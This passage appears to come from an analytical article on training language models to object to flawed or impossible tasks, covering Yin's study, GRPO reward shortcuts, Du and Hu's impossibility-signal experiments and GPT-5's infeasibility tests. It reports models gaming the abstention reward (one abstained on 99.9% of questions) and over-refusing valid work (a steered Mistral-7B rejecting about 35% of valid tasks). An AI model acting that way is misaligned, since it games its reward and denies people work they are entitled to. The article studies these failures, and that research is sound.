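The ordinary model recognized most of the defects when asked to look for them, but usually did not mention them when told to act. Training eliminated this difference and reduced the rejection of sound claims from 8.9% to 1.1%. If the model had only become more willing to object, it would have rejected more sound claims as well as more flawed ones. It must therefore have become better at telling the two apart, at least on these tasks.

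The 40 rated responses per model in that set came from only eight task templates. Yin gives a 95% interval of 91.2% to 100% for the trained model, calculated as if all 40 responses were independent. If each template counted only once, a perfect score would have a lower bound of about 68%. The training used the same families of tasks, and Yin doesn't document whether individual test problems also appeared in training. Of the 281 sound claims, only five were explicitly held out. The trained model accepted all five, but for the other claims it may have learned to recognize templates.

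The study also doesn't show that the reward helped. Warm-up finetuning alone reached 100%, so GRPO could not improve the score. Yin acknowledges this and attributes the effect mainly to the warm-up.

The placebo rejected 91.1% of the sound claims, but when it was told to act, raters gave it credit on only 5% of the flawed ones. Its warm-up had paired each prompt with an answer to a different prompt, so it presumably learned to object without learning what to object to. The 60 GRPO steps that followed used the correct labels but didn't fix the problem.

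One likely reason is the judge that supplied the reward. The judge, a language model, rated 56.2% of the placebo's responses correct, compared with 5% in two separate sessions where the raters were not told which model had written each response. These raters were also language models, and Yin did not record which ones. The two sessions agreed on all 160 responses from the main test, but their raters could make the same mistakes. The figures for sound claims come from the automatic judge. A recheck of 18 of the trained model's responses to sound claims found no false rejections in one session and one in the other.

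Yin also looked for signs of active checking, such as redoing a calculation or comparing figures, and found almost none in any of the models. The trained model named the specific defect in each flawed claim, but it seems to have recognized familiar kinds of defect without working through the numbers. That may be enough to catch survivorship bias, which a reader can often spot from the description, but it would not be enough to catch a contradiction that appears only after several steps of algebra.

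### Two possible shortcuts

Yin cites two papers on how training of this kind might go wrong. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO rewards a lucky guess as strongly as a reasoned answer. Rare successes get the largest advantages, even when the model picked one of four options at random.

They did not study abstention, but the argument easily applies to it. "I don't know" is the right answer to every flawed problem, so a model can be right without noticing the flaw. Even if the model writes the phrase at random, the update will reinforce it.

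When GRPO gives a reward of 0 for both wrong answers and false abstentions, solvable problems correct this habit only if the model sometimes solves them. The model could therefore learn to abstain on hard or unfamiliar problems whether or not they are flawed. A penalty for false abstention would prevent this.

The evidence that lucky guesses do much harm is modest. Wang, Basu and colleagues replaced GRPO's advantage, which gives extra weight to rare successes, with one that gives every correct answer the same weight. As they predicted, this raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four tests with few possible answers, from 38.5% to 43.1%, and barely changed it on four open-answer tests. But DAPO, an existing variant of GRPO, reached 42.8% on the first four tests, so equal weighting is not the only way to get a similar gain.

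Zhang and colleagues' search models failed more dramatically. In one experiment without warm-up, abstaining earned a fixed reward of 0.05, and the model abstained on 99.9% of questions. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a model that maximized its reward would abstain only when its chance of being right was below 5%. GRPO's scaling may explain the difference. When every attempted answer in a group is wrong, it turns even a tiny reward for abstaining into a full-sized advantage. Early in training, when the model often fails, this could teach it to abstain before it has learned to search well.

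The second paper Yin cites, *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026), examines whether a model that recognizes an impossible task acts on that recognition. Du and Hu studied mathematics and programming tasks that break a formal rule. One task was to find the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, and a model answered 0. They looked for a direction (a weighted combination of the model's internal activations) that would separate impossible tasks from possible ones before the model began to write.

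They found a direction associated with impossible tasks in all 11 models they tested, which had 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. It ranked a random impossible task above a random possible one 93.9% of the time on average. Its cosine similarity with the direction associated with refusing harmful requests averaged 0.087, where 1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular. The models' signal for impossibility was therefore almost unrelated to the signal behind their safety refusals, so teaching a model to refuse harmful requests probably does little to make it point out impossible ones.

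Du and Hu also changed the models' behavior in both directions by strengthening or weakening the impossibility signal. At the highest strength, Mistral-7B treated about 35% of the valid programming tasks it had previously answered as invalid, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. The same signal can therefore lead to correct or false objections, depending on how readily the model acts on it.

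These models had no special training in abstention, so the experiment doesn't show what the rewards for unanswerable problems change. It does suggest that training could raise the abstention rate in two ways, by linking abstention to the existing signal for impossibility or to something that merely accompanies flawed problems in the training data, such as vague wording. Measuring the signal before and after training could help distinguish the two.

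Du and Hu also warn against treating all unanswerable questions as one category. A question may break a rule, as when it asks for an undefined cotangent, it may come with a passage that lacks the evidence for an answer, or it may assume something false. They limit their main conclusions to questions that break a rule. SelfAware's questions about taste or the distant future are another kind, so a model that abstains on them has not necessarily applied what it learned from flawed mathematics.

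### Infeasible tasks in a commercial model

OpenAI's system card for its commercial model GPT-5, published in August 2025, also describes rewarding the model for admitting that a task is infeasible. The tests include questions about images that the testers had removed. A good result on these questions alone would have the same weakness as a high score on SelfAware, since a model that always reported a missing image would pass. The testers could control for this by asking the same questions with the images present and counting how often the model still claims that it can't see them. To measure the reward's effect, OpenAI would also have to compare GPT-5 with a version trained without the reward, because successive commercial models differ in many other ways.
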